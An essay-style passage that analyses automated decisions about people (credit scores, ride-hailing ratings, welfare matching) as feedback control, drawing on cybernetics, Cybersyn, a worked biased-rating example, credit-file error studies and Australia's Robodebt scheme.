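# Automated decisions about people as feedback control: information asymmetry and the right to contest

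## Automated decisions and the idea of governing by feedback

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly, such as refusing credit or closing a work account. The decision-maker is the organisation that runs the software and answers for its decisions, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Banks, employers, online platforms and public agencies typically make such decisions by collecting information about people, reducing it to a category or a number, and attaching a consequence to the result. The consequence often changes how people behave, and the organisation then measures that behaviour again. Engineers and social scientists have therefore described this process as feedback control, the principle on which a thermostat works. The description dates from about the time of the first electronic computers, as does the worry that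 people who receive a system's orders have no way to answer them.

### Records, scores and decisions

Consumer credit is the most familiar case. In the United States, credit bureaus keep files on borrowers, and FICO turns a borrower's file into a number that represents the risk of lending to them. A general-purpose version of the score has existed since 1989. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) lists the score's main components: payment history counts for 35 per cent, the amounts owed for 30 per cent and the length of the credit history for 15 per cent. A lender can compare the number with a cutoff and refuse an application without anyone reading the file.

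Platforms manage workers in a similar way. Handy, an app for hiring house cleaners, reserves the right in its worker agreement to deactivate anyone whose average rating falls below a minimum. Uber, Lyft and TaskRabbit combine customer ratings with data their apps record automatically, such as how often a worker accepts or cancels jobs.

Suppose a welfare agency receives two reports of a claimant's earnings, one from her and one from her employer. Software compares the two, and if they differ by more than a set amount, it stops the payment and sends a letter.

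A record is an entry about something that happened or is supposed to have happened, such as a payment arriving on the ninth or a customer giving two stars. A score is calculated from records, and it depends on somebody's choice of what to count and how heavily to weight it. A decision attaches a consequence to the score or directly to the record, as in the welfare case, where a score isn't necessary.

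The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman whose credit file wrongly shows a missed payment. The scoring firm calculated her score correctly from the credit bureau's false record, and the bank applied its cutoff correctly to the score. She has to complain to the bureau, even though it was the bank that refused her. A borrower can also have a grievance when the records are accurate. A young borrower who has paid every bill on time still loses points for her short credit history, and her objection is to the weights used to calculate the score.

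A decision can count as automated even when a person takes the last step. For example, software may recommend a refusal that an officer then signs. If the officer almost always signs, the software still mostly determines the decision.

### In what sense these systems govern

Governing here means setting a standard, gathering information about whether people meet it, and acting to change what they do. Companies can govern in this sense too. Handy sets a minimum rating, uses customers' stars to check whether cleaners meet it, and influences how they work through the prospect of deactivation.

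The bank is a less obvious case, since its aim is to avoid losses and it may not want to change how anyone lives. But borrowers who learn that late payment lowers their score have a reason to pay on time. Sociologists call it reactivity when people respond to a measure by changing what it measures. Cristianini and Scantamburlo take the term from research on schools and universities, which changed how they selected students and spent money once rankings appeared. They also cite a figure for what a rating can be worth on eBay, where the average price of the same item can be 3 per cent higher when the seller is top-rated.

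Cristianini and Scantamburlo conclude from this that if lenders introduced credit scoring to speed up their own decisions, and it ended up changing how consumers behave, then its purpose is to regulate consumers, whatever its designers intended. They rely on a maxim of the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". Taken literally, the maxim makes every side effect a purpose, which seems too strong. Even so, a lender cannot show that its score governs nobody by explaining that it only meant to estimate risk.

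Reactivity also depends on people knowing what affects their score. A cleaner can see her star ratings and adapt to them, but a welfare claimant who has never heard of the matching rule cannot adapt to it and first learns of the system when the payments stop.

People who may not think of themselves as measuring anything do much of the measuring. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "social machine" for an arrangement in which humans and technical devices each perform part of a task that neither could easily perform alone. A passenger who gives a driver four stars is functioning as a sensor, though she may think she is leaving a comment. Her rating counts towards whether the driver goes on working, but no passenger controls the result. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also count assembly lines and bureaucracies as social machines. According to an LSE blog post, one difference from older systems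 of control is that the algorithm does much of the updating, in ways an outside observer cannot follow, whereas earlier systems ran on rules that programmers had written.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018) defines this kind of governing in *Algorithmic regulation*. She applies the term to decision-making systems that regulate a domain of activity "in order to manage ...". These systems systematically collect real-time data from the many changing components of the environment they regulate, and continually generate knowledge from it through computation. They use this knowledge to identify how their own operations should change to meet a goal fixed in advance and, if necessary, make those changes automatically or prompt someone to make them.

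The definition assumes that somebody sets the goal beforehand, and it does not require that the people being regulated help choose it. The system then refines its own operation according to its own measure of success. A platform that wrongly deactivates good drivers will correct itself only if losing them changes something the platform tracks.

The definition is also narrower than "automated decision". A ride-hailing platform fits it almost perfectly. Credit scoring fits more loosely, because a lender may consult the score only when someone applies. An agency that compares tax records with benefit claims once a year, and never checks how many of its suspensions were mistakes, makes thousands of automated decisions but hardly practises algorithmic regulation. A system can harm people whether its feedback works badly or is missing altogether.

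### Wiener and the orders that come from above

The vocabulary comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which meant predicting the paths of the aircraft and the shell and correcting the aim as new observations arrived. The work convinced him that control depends on communication, and above all on feedback loops, in which a system measures the effects of one action and uses them to adjust the next. In 1948 he described the new science of cybernetics as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine", which the historian Eden Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, calls one of the field's most cited definitions.

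It was less clear whether society belonged on the list after animals and machines. Mueller, in *Control*, collects passages in which Wiener seems to answer both yes and no. In 1964 Wiener wrote that the science of control applied to sociology and economics as well as to engineering. Yet in his earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings* he had rejected hierarchies in which "all orders come from above, and none return", and offered the book as a protest against the inhuman use of people. Mueller goes further than the quoted words, adding that where people are under control, feedback from them should also control those who govern.

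The warning must be applied with care, because in one sense modern systems receive a great deal of feedback from the people they govern. They collect a driver's location, cancellations and ratings all day. However, these are measurements of the driver, like a thermometer's readings of a room. Unlike a room, a driver may think the target, such as a minimum rating, is unfair, or may know that a one-star review came from a drunk passenger, and the measurements don't include this information.

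### Cybersyn and the citizens' meter

Chile made one of the most ambitious attempts to apply cybernetics to government. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a programme of socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken control of more than 150 enterprises, though it had limited experience of managing any. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer arrived in November 1971 and within days proposed the project that became Cybersyn.

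Beer explains in *Brain of the Firm* that economic statistics in advanced countries arrived perhaps nine months late, so governments were always acting on conditions that had passed. Cybersyn would use daily figures instead. Chile could not afford to import computers, so the team used telex machines, a kind of teleprinter, to link factories to a mainframe in Santiago. Ten or a dozen figures a day proved enough for each plant, including stocks of raw materials and the share of the workforce present, which Beer used as a rough gauge of morale. Software flagged figures that fell outside the plant's normal range.

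The system was meant to give the people it measured a say in the measuring, and time to fix a problem before anyone above them heard of it. A warning went first to the plant's own managers. If they did not fix the problem within a set recovery time, the warning passed automatically to the level above, and so on, in principle up to the minister. Beer saw that the system "could become oppressive" at this point, and wanted the workers' committees to help set the recovery times and agree to them. A factory could also add its own measures without declaring what they measured. Beer admits that, in practice, the teams who modelled the factories did not always seek the workers' agreement in the intended spirit.

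Cybersyn regulated factories, so it is a limited guide to decisions about individuals. Beer's parallel proposal of March 1972 concerned citizens directly. It started from the law of requisite variety, formulated by the psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby, which holds that a regulator needs a range of responses as wide as the range of conditions it has to handle. Television now let a government address the whole nation every day, but the nation's replies still travelled slowly through parties, elections and offices. Beer predicted that the pressure would build until it caused unrest, and concluded that people needed a return channel as fast as the broadcast.

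Beer did not want opinion polls. He argued that whoever writes the questions decides what people can answer, and that respondents who fear identification may not answer truthfully. He instead proposed an "algedonic" meter, named from the Greek for pain and pleasure. Viewers could turn its dial to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction, without giving reasons. Mueller describes a meter in every home, but Beer's outline has samples of citizens watching in official premises, with about one meter for every three people. A circuit would add up the settings and show the total on a large dial in the television studio, visible to the politicians and the public. Both groups had to see it so that viewers would know that the government knew what they felt.

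Beer's son built a prototype with ten meters. About fifteen friends from the project tried it on a lecturer and quickly learned to rig it, plotting to confuse him by alternating approval and disapproval. A larger experiment in a factory never took place.

Mueller objects that the scheme did not explain how a reading on the dial would become law or whether it would bind anybody. This objection seems right. The dial also registers how strongly people object, but not what they object to. A pensioner whose payments have stopped because of a clerical error could turn her knob as far as it goes, and the national total would barely move. She needs contestation, which is a challenge that the decision-maker must consider and that can change the outcome.

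The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended all of this work before anyone could learn how Cybersyn would have governed. By then the operations room was working on an experimental basis, and the telex network had proved useful during the truck owners' strike of October 1972, when it carried 2,000 messages a day by Beer's estimate and helped the government direct fuel and transport. During the strike, people used the network to communicate quickly in an emergency, which is different from automatic regulation.

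### O'Reilly's proposal

The idea reappeared in Silicon Valley in 2013. The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* reports the critic Evgeny Morozov's argument that a line runs from Cybersyn through the data-driven methods of Amazon and Uber to "algorithmic regulation". *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) claims more cautiously that Cybersyn was an early instance of algorithmic regulation.

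The publisher Tim O'Reilly set out the modern version in an essay collection on open data, in the chapter that appears as Beyond Transparency's *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*. He asks what car electronics, autopilots, fraud detection and spam filtering have in common, and finds four features:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. real-time measurement of whether the outcome is being achieved;
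3. algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. periodic, deeper checks on whether the algorithms themselves are correct.

Medina shows that Cybersyn had the first three, at least in outline, with higher industrial production as the desired outcome. The coup left little chance for the fourth.

O'Reilly complains that ordinary regulation sets fixed rules and seldom checks whether they achieve anything. He thinks laws should specify goals, rights and limits, while regulators revise the detailed rules beneath them as programmers revise code. His best-known example is taxis. Ride services ask every passenger to rate the driver, and "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated". He argues that reputation protects customers better than any amount of licensing.

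The complaint is reasonable, since an untested rule can do harm for decades. O'Reilly also warns that data collected for one purpose end up being used for others, and he asks that the data behind determinations be auditable and, where possible, open to the public. But he overlooks a benefit of slower enforcement when he compares the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, with Google. When the commission's models flag a suspicious hedge fund, enforcement enters "a long loop of investigation and negotiation", whereas Google quickly changes its rules when it detects a new kind of spam. O'Reilly treats the long loop as delay, but it also gives an honest fund with unusually good results a chance to explain them.

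His other safeguard is competition, because users can judge Google's results for themselves and go to Bing if they dislike them. That protects the person searching but does little for the owner of a website that Google has wrongly demoted. Similarly, in the taxi example, passengers rate drivers and the platform removes those with poor ratings, but the chapter describes no way for a driver to dispute a rating. Medina suggests that people should work out how to make algorithms function more like law, rather than trying to make law behave more like an algorithm, and should pay attention to how institutions develop, adopt and oversee algorithms.

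### Two laws and two meanings of "controller"

European Union law already regulates some of these systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data and gives people rights over it, including some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes duties on those who supply and use AI systems, depending on how risky the use is.

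The word "controller" means different things in control theory and in the GDPR. In control theory, a controller is the part of a system that compares a measurement with a target, the state it is meant to bring about, and acts on the difference. In the GDPR, a controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. "Data controller" is the clearer name for this legal role. When a bank's software compares an applicant's score with a cutoff and refuses the loan, the software is the controller, and the bank, as data controller, owes the applicant an answer.

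## The feedback loop: target, measurement and action

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how one system can steer another. Engineers call the steered system the plant, whether it is a furnace or an aircraft. In Cristianini and Scantamburlo's account, a controller observes the state of the plant, compares it with the target, acts on the plant to change its state, and then observes again. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and measures 17, it turns on the boiler and keeps measuring until the temperature reaches 20.

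A feedback controller needs a sensor, an actuator (the device that acts on the system being controlled) and a rule for choosing an action based on the gap between the target and the sensor's reading. A ride-hailing platform has a rough counterpart for each part of the loop.

| Part | Heated room | Driver on a ride-hailing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The driver and the service she gives |
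| Sensor | A thermometer | Passengers awarding stars |
| Target | 20 degrees | A minimum average rating |
| Actuator | The boiler | The score, and the work that depends on it |

The loop has no obvious actuator, since nothing on the platform moves a driver the way a boiler heats a room. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that the power to change someone's score takes the actuator's place, because people react to being measured (reactivity). A rating that nobody consulted would only measure drivers. Once the platform withholds work from drivers whose rating is below the minimum, the rating also puts pressure on them.

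That pressure can have unintended effects. Alex Rosenblat, quoted by Cristianini and Scantamburlo, reported in 2018 that on some Uber services a driver whose rating fell below 4.6 stars out of 5 could lose access to the app. Some drivers therefore put up with bad behaviour from passengers rather than risk a retaliatory review. The rating is only a proxy for good service, but it is what drivers respond to. Universities even hired "ranking managers" to improve their place in the league tables.

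### Open and closed loops

A controller can also act without checking the result, which engineers call open-loop control. Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of heating a plate to 150°F in a room at 70°F. Each watt of power raises the plate's temperature by one degree, so the simplest controller supplies a constant 80 watts. If the room is actually at 65°F, the plate settles five degrees too cold, and the controller does not correct the error.

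Boyd's second controller has a thermometer. It starts from the same 80 watts and adds 10 watts for every degree the plate is below the target. This is closed-loop control, because the result of each action affects the next one. In the same cold room, the plate now settles less than half a degree below the target, one eleventh of the shortfall without feedback.

But unlike the open-loop controller, the closed-loop controller depends on a thermometer, so measurement errors affect the plate's temperature. With Boyd's numbers, a thermometer that reads two degrees low would make the closed-loop controller overheat the plate by about 1.8 degrees. Stronger feedback would correct more of the effect of a cold room but also pass on more of the thermometer's error.

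Engineers cannot always design a controller that corrects for a biased sensor. Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007), in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias*, found that in systems with one input and one output, a standard type of controller cannot bring the output to its target in the long run if the sensor has a constant bias and the actuator a constant offset. The controller has to use the sensor's readings to correct the offset, so the sensor's bias carries over into the output.

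### An illustration: the biased rating

The same thing can happen to a person. In this example, the target, r = 4.6, is the cut-off Rosenblat reported, and the other numbers are invented. Let x be the true quality of a driver's service, meaning the average rating she would get from passengers who judged only the service. Her recorded rating is m = x + b, where b is a constant bias. Suppose b = −0.2, because some passengers mark her down for her accent.

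Each month she looks at her rating and improves her service by half the gap between the rating and the target:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(r − m(t))

She starts at x = 4.5. Her recorded rating is 4.3, which is 0.3 short of the target, so she improves by 0.15.

| Month | True quality x | Recorded rating m | Gap r − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.725 | 4.525 | 0.075 |
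| Long run | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0 |

The gap between her recorded rating and the published minimum of 4.6 halves every month, so by the platform's own measure the loop has worked. But because her passengers' prejudice lowers her ratings, her service has had to approach 4.8 for her recorded rating to approach 4.6. A colleague whose passengers have no such prejudice meets the same minimum with service worth 4.6.

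The bias passes through in full because of the way she adjusts. Each month's improvement adds to the earlier ones, so the quality of her service reflects the sum of all past gaps. Engineers call this integral action. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, explains that integral action ensures that no error remains once the system has settled. That is normally an advantage, but here the error it removes is the recorded one, which includes the bias.

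With a larger bias, b = −0.5, she would need a true quality of 5.1 on a scale that stops at 5. She could give perfect service, receive a recorded rating of 4.5, and lose her account.

### Why the readings cannot reveal the bias

One might hope that the platform would notice the problem if it studied its ratings carefully enough. To see why it would not, add b to both sides of the driver's rule. The left side becomes x(t+1) + b, which is next month's recorded rating, and on the right x(t) + b is this month's:

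m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.5(r − m(t))

The bias has dropped out, so next month's rating depends only on this month's rating and the target. A second driver with no bias against her, whose true quality starts at 4.3, would get the same recorded ratings as the first driver (4.3, 4.45, 4.525 and so on). Even after ten years of ratings, the platform could not tell which driver was giving the better service.

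In control theory terms, the system is not observable. FBSwiki's *Output Feedback* defines a linear system as observable if measurements of its inputs and outputs over a period are enough to determine its state. Here the state has two unknown parts, x and b, and the first reading gives their sum. After subtracting the target's known contribution, the second reading gives half that sum and the third gives a quarter. Later readings therefore only repeat the information in the first, and finding x and b separately requires two independent pieces of information.

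The result does not depend on the figure of one half, because the bias cancels whenever the change in the driver's service depends only on her recorded rating. If improvement became harder as she approached perfection, the bias would leave a trace, since she would improve more slowly than one would expect from her ratings. But the platform could use that trace only if it already knew how hard she found it to improve. Real ratings also vary from month to month for many reasons, which would make such a faint trace harder to find.

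Evidence of the bias therefore has to come from outside the loop, for example from a second sensor. According to Rosenblat, Uber used the accelerometers, gyroscopes and GPS in drivers' phones to produce reports on how safely they drove. If passengers kept complaining of rough driving while the phone recorded gentle braking, there would be reason to investigate, though the disagreement would show only that at least one of the two sensors was wrong. The platform could also send test riders whose standards it knew.

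The driver can also provide information about b that another thousand ratings would not. She may have heard the remarks about her accent, or kept a message from a passenger who threatened her with one star. The platform need not simply believe her, because a driver who gives poor service also has reason to claim that her passengers are biased. But it does need to check what she says and be able to correct the rating if she is right, since hearing her complaint without changing anything leaves the equations the same.

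### Which systems close the loop

Rating platforms come close to a textbook feedback loop. They measure people continually, the consequences follow quickly, and the next measurements show how people responded. Some public schemes work the same way. The Dutch city of Enschede invested €36 million in an app that profiles how each user travels and rewards cycling and walking, with the stated aim of changing people's behaviour.

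Much automated decision-making is open-loop for some of the people it affects. Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants and invites the top 20 to interview. The software never measures the other 480 again, and their later careers have no effect on it. If it undervalued any of them, no later measurement will reveal the mistake, so they gain nothing from the self-correction that people praise in feedback systems.

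Credit scoring has two feedback loops that run at different speeds. In one, the borrower responds to her score, and the effect takes months or years to show. In the other, the lender may refit its scoring model to the repayments it observes. But the lender sees no repayments from people it refused, so the second loop gives it no feedback on whether those refusals were wrong. Other loops amplify errors. For example, people may avoid someone because of a low score, which lowers the score further.

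Loops can also interfere with one another. Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, present software for analysing connected AI systems. They suggest modelling a market such as ride-hailing as two systems in sequence, one giving incentives to drivers and the other to customers. A price rise in the second system might annoy passengers and lower the ratings of drivers who had changed nothing. They also observe that sharing-economy platforms act with very little human oversight, because the platforms need to act faster than people can supervise them. There may therefore be nobody able to connect the price rise with the lower ratings.

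### Fairness over many rounds

Feedback also changes what it means to treat people equally. In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) apply two ideas from civil rights law to the loop. Equal treatment means that similar people should receive the same decision in a single pass, while equal impact concerns their average outcomes over many passes.

The two can conflict, as their lending example shows. Suppose a lender offers the same $50,000 of credit to everyone who has never defaulted. People in a poorer group are more likely to default on a loan of that size, and the lender then turns away those who do. If the lender instead capped each loan at three times the applicant's salary, the poorer group would receive smaller offers, but its members might then repay, build a credit history and do better in the long run.

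Formally, let y_i(j) be person i's outcome in round j. Equal impact requires the average of y_i(0) to y_i(k) to approach a fixed number as k grows. This number must be the same for everyone, or for everyone in a class that the rules may legitimately distinguish, such as an income band. It must also not depend on where the person started, so a bad first year should not affect their long-run average.

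Such an average may not exist. Nazarov and colleagues use a condition that guarantees it, called contraction on average. Under this condition, two copies of the system that start in different states must, on average, move closer by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Two drivers who follow the rule in the illustration and face the same bias move closer, because the difference in their quality halves each month. However, Zhou and colleagues report an earlier finding that integral action can destroy this property when a controller steers a whole population, so where people end up may depend on where they began.

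If the drivers face different biases, their service settles at different levels even though both recorded ratings settle at 4.6. An auditor who used the platform's records to test for equal impact would miss this inequality. The mathematics of long-run fairness is useful, but it requires properly measured outcomes.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated mortgage lending. Each of five trials followed 1,000 artificial households from 2002 to 2020, with races and incomes drawn from US census figures. The lender approved everyone for the first two years. After that it refitted a scorecard every year, using past defaults and whether income was above $15,000, and approved households that scored above 0.4. The default rates of Black, white and Asian households fell towards a similar level, which the paper presents as a sign that equal impact is possible.

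The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The simulation draws each household's income afresh every year, so a household that is poor one year is no more likely than others of its race to be poor the next. The paper's sample scorecard gives 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and none for a lower one, and it subtracts points for past defaults. A household earning $14,000 that had never defaulted would score zero and get no mortgage. Its default rate would still be zero, because only a household with a loan can default.

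### People are not thermostats

People, unlike a heated plate, can learn how the controller works and change their behaviour to suit, and they don't need to know much to do so. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions*, argue that once people infer that a platform rewards some signal, they experiment and copy one another's tactics. If a new rule blocks one tactic, they may switch to a similar one, and the platform sees the forbidden behaviour decline while people pursue the same aim in another way. A driver might ask every passenger for five stars, or avoid the streets outside bars at closing time. Either could raise m without raising x. In the equations this is a positive b, which can't be seen in the ratings any more than the prejudice can.

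Zhou and colleagues point out that in classical control, the equations describing the system being controlled do not change because the controller acts on it. But sending people information about themselves can create a feedback loop that did not exist when the developers collected their data, and this may invalidate a model built on those data. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat each user's response as probabilistic and assume that users may ignore the system's outputs.

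That deals with unpredictability, but disagreement is harder to model. If a driver ignores her falling rating because she thinks 4.6 is an unreasonable minimum, the model can assign a probability to her failure to respond. It can't represent her reason, because the target is set outside the model and drivers' behaviour does not change it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo make a related point about platforms for domestic work, which are designed on the assumption that everyone accepts the rules, including the rule that customers' ratings determine what workers earn. They think this may be harmless on eBay, where people choose to take part, but less so when a public body imposes the rules on citizens.

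Mueller goes further and rejects the comparison between societies and machines. He argues that a society has no single objective and that its members disagree about who should exercise control and what to do with it. He accepts that an organisation is more like a machine, because it is supposed to have a well-specified objective, so this part of his argument seems compatible with describing a ride-hailing company as a controller. But the drivers have their own objectives, such as earning a decent income and getting home safely, and the company's objective does not replace them.

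His other demand, that feedback from the people being controlled should itself exert control, is compatible with the mathematics. FBSwiki defines feedback as two systems connected so that each influences the other, without specifying which is in charge. One could write a second equation in which r changes when enough drivers object to it, but getting a platform to abide by that equation would be difficult.

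The control analogy shows where a mistake enters the loop and why more data of the same kind may never expose it. It doesn't cover whether 4.6 is a reasonable standard for a driver, or who should decide.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Beer (2002), in *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, said that the purpose of a system is what it does. He presented this as a plain fact and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. Taken literally, the maxim has the awkward implication that the purpose of a platform with a biased rating is to hold this driver to 4.8, whatever minimum it publishes.

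The writer Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that, by its reasoning, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure as many patients as it can and partly failing, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people.

Alexander collected several readers' defences of Beer in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One said that outsiders cannot tell which effects somebody intended, so they should treat the system as a black box and go by its behaviour. Alexander replied that we often can tell, for instance from what people say they want and who lobbied them. He added that knowing what an agency is trying to do helps us predict its actions even when it keeps failing.

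Another reader pointed out that Beer was a management consultant whose clients would defend a failing system by restating its purpose. On this reading, Beer used the maxim to reply that anyone who keeps a system running after learning its results has accepted those results.

Alexander seems right about the ordinary meaning of "purpose", and the consultant's version survives his objection, but that version applies only to results that somebody knows about. The managers of the platform in the illustration don't know that it holds one driver to a stricter standard, and its ratings will never reveal this. They could honestly say that they didn't intend it. Once she had shown them good evidence of the bias, they could no longer say they didn't know, and if they then left her rating alone, the stricter standard would be their decision. A platform can avoid having to make that decision by giving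 drivers no way to complain.

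## Representation: the version of a person that the system acts on

The ride-hailing platform in the illustration could close a driver's account because of her recorded rating, without observing the true quality of her service. In other automated decisions, too, the software acts on a representation of the person, which consists of all the records, categories, scores and predictions that the system holds or infers about them and uses to decide. Being a careful driver or a reliable borrower affects the decision only if it shows up in that representation.

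Several related terms differ slightly from "representation". Personal data, the term used in the GDPR, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a lot that plays no part in a decision, such as an old phone number in a bank's email archive. A profile is a summary compiled to judge or predict something about a person, such as what she is likely to buy. A representation may include a profile, but it can also be as little as a single income figure that leads a welfare agency to stop a payment. Sociologists use "data double" for the copy of a person made up of the traces she leaves in many systems, from travel cards to medical records. A representation belongs to one system, so a bank and a welfare agency can act on different versions of the same woman, and one version may be right while the other is wrong.

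A representation can also include facts about other people. If a lender charges an applicant more because many borrowers in her postcode default, the postcode's default rate is part of her representation, even if she has never missed a payment.

### Turning qualities into numbers

Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw on work on rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who call turning qualities into quantities "commensuration". Commensuration simplifies complicated information and makes unlike things comparable. But people who rely on the resulting number stop paying attention to whatever its designers left out. For example, a ranking that counts graduate students and highly cited researchers gives only a limited idea of what a university offers.

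An average can hide differences between people's records. Suppose two drivers each receive ten ratings. One gets six fives and four fours, and the other gets nine fives and a one. Both average 4.6, but the first driver is consistently good, while the second had nine excellent trips and one terrible one, or perhaps one drunk passenger. The platform could tell the two records apart by checking the individual ratings, but those wouldn't show why the second driver got a one.

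The information a score leaves out matters when it would have changed the decision. The omission alone isn't enough to condemn scoring, because a loan officer who interviews every applicant also misses things and may be prejudiced. Scores at least make it possible to check whether similar applicants received similar treatment.

People also learn to describe themselves in the system's terms. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, cites research on people who deliberately leave traces of behaviour that they hope credit-scoring software will treat favourably. Writing about recommender systems, such as the software that selects posts for a social media feed, he argues that even users who can adjust the system must first work out how to express their goals and values as something measurable. A person who wants to correct her representation may face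 a similar difficulty, since a form with one box for annual income cannot record that she earned all of it before Christmas.

### Six ways to be wrong about someone

Errors differ in where they enter the representation, and this affects who is in a position to notice them.

| Error | Example | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False record | A credit file shows a missed payment that the borrower in fact made | The borrower, if she sees the file; the lender only by checking with the source |
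| Another person's record | A credit bureau puts a namesake's debt in her file | The borrower, at a glance; the bureau, by comparing dates of birth |
| Stale record | An agency keeps writing to an address she has left | The agency, if letters come back; she may not know that anyone is writing |
| Poor proxy | Passengers' stars stand in for quality of service | Usually only an outside auditor with a separate measure, though a driver may suspect it |
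| Wrong inference | An agency infers from an annual total that she earned money every fortnight | The claimant, who knows when she worked; the agency, if it asks her employer |
| Sound group statistic that is false of this individual | One in five borrowers with short credit histories defaults, but she would have repaid | Nobody before the event; an auditor can check only the group figure |

A borrower who finds a false record can usually refute it with evidence such as a bank statement. A poor proxy, such as a biased rating, is harder to expose because the evidence has to come from a separate measure. A platform whose ratings look normal has little reason to seek one.

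A system can draw a wrong inference even when every record is true. This error differs from a misleading group statistic because the decision-maker could have found out the truth at the time. In June, a decision-maker can check whether someone worked in May, but nobody yet knows whether a new borrower will repay.

### How often credit files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes the first national study of credit report accuracy to involve borrowers, lenders, credit bureaus and FICO together. Researchers helped 1,001 people review 2,968 credit reports and encouraged them to dispute any mistake that could affect their score through the ordinary legal process. FICO calculated what each score would be if every complaint were correct, and the researchers worked out the actual effect after the bureaus responded.

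Of the participants, 262 (26 per cent) disputed at least one report. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people (21 per cent of all participants), and 129 people's scores (13 per cent) changed as a result. For 5.2 per cent, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk tier, which might get them a cheaper car loan.

The study counted errors according to how the bureaus responded to disputes. It did not count an error if a bureau refused to change an entry, although the Federal Trade Commission acknowledges that some of those entries may have been false. The broader definition counted an error if a bureau deleted an account because it could not confirm that the account existed, even though the account might have been real. Under the strictest definition, which required the bureau to change every disputed item, only 9.7 per cent of participants had a confirmed error. Participants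 mostly disputed entries that hurt them, so the study could not measure mistakes in borrowers' favour. Only 3.9 per cent of the people invited took part, though they resembled the others in most of the factors that might affect a score.

People drew opposite conclusions from these figures. The director of the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau called them "eye-opening". PERC (2017), a research organisation that had done a similar study, concluded that credit reports were more accurate than people had believed. Part of the difference comes from whether one counts reports or people. The score changed for 7.1 per cent of the reports but for 13 per cent of the people, because each person had about three reports. A lender who consults one report can use the percentage of reports, but a borrower has reason to care about all of hers.

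More recent evidence is weaker. For *Credit Checkup*, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their own files. Money Talks News reports that about 3,200 of 4,300 managed to, and that 44 per cent found at least one error. More than a quarter found serious errors involving debts. But the volunteers were not a representative sample, and some of the mistakes were only misspelled names or wrong addresses. When NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, needed a national error rate, it still relied on the 2012 study. NCLC also lists mistakes that are easy to recognise once someone sees the file, including debts run up by identity thieves and living people marked as dead.

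The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting between January 2024 and June 2025 (CFPB 2025). Complaints about the three largest bureaus had increased by almost 3,000 per cent since the start of 2020. It seems unlikely that the files worsened that much, so some of the increase may reflect easier ways to complain.

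The number of corrections can also change without any change in the number of errors. According to ProPublica, TransUnion's rate of resolving these complaints in consumers' favour began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and by October it was about half its former level. If the 2012 study were repeated and bureaus handled its disputes in the same way, the confirmed error rate would fall sharply even if no file had become more accurate.

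### Robodebt: true records and false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a system can reach false conclusions from accurate records. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government ran this automated programme through Centrelink, its benefits agency, to recover overpaid benefits.

Justice Murphy (2021) explains how Robodebt worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The law based a person's benefit on her income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods. The software divided those totals evenly into fortnights and compared the results with what the person had reported.

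Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income she reports | No report needed | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, and dividing by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight. The averaging keeps the annual total right but moves half of her earnings into fortnights when she earned nothing, so all 13 of her truthful reports look false. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule with invented figures), she would appear to have been overpaid by $450 a fortnight, a debt of $5,850 over the 13 fortnights.

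The calculation would have worked for someone with a steady income, but few recipients had one. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing on Austaxpolicy, analysed government data on recipients with earnings and found that fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout a financial year. The figure was about 5 per cent for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Governments had spent decades encouraging recipients to take casual and part-time work, which made steady incomes less likely.

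#### Who had to prove what

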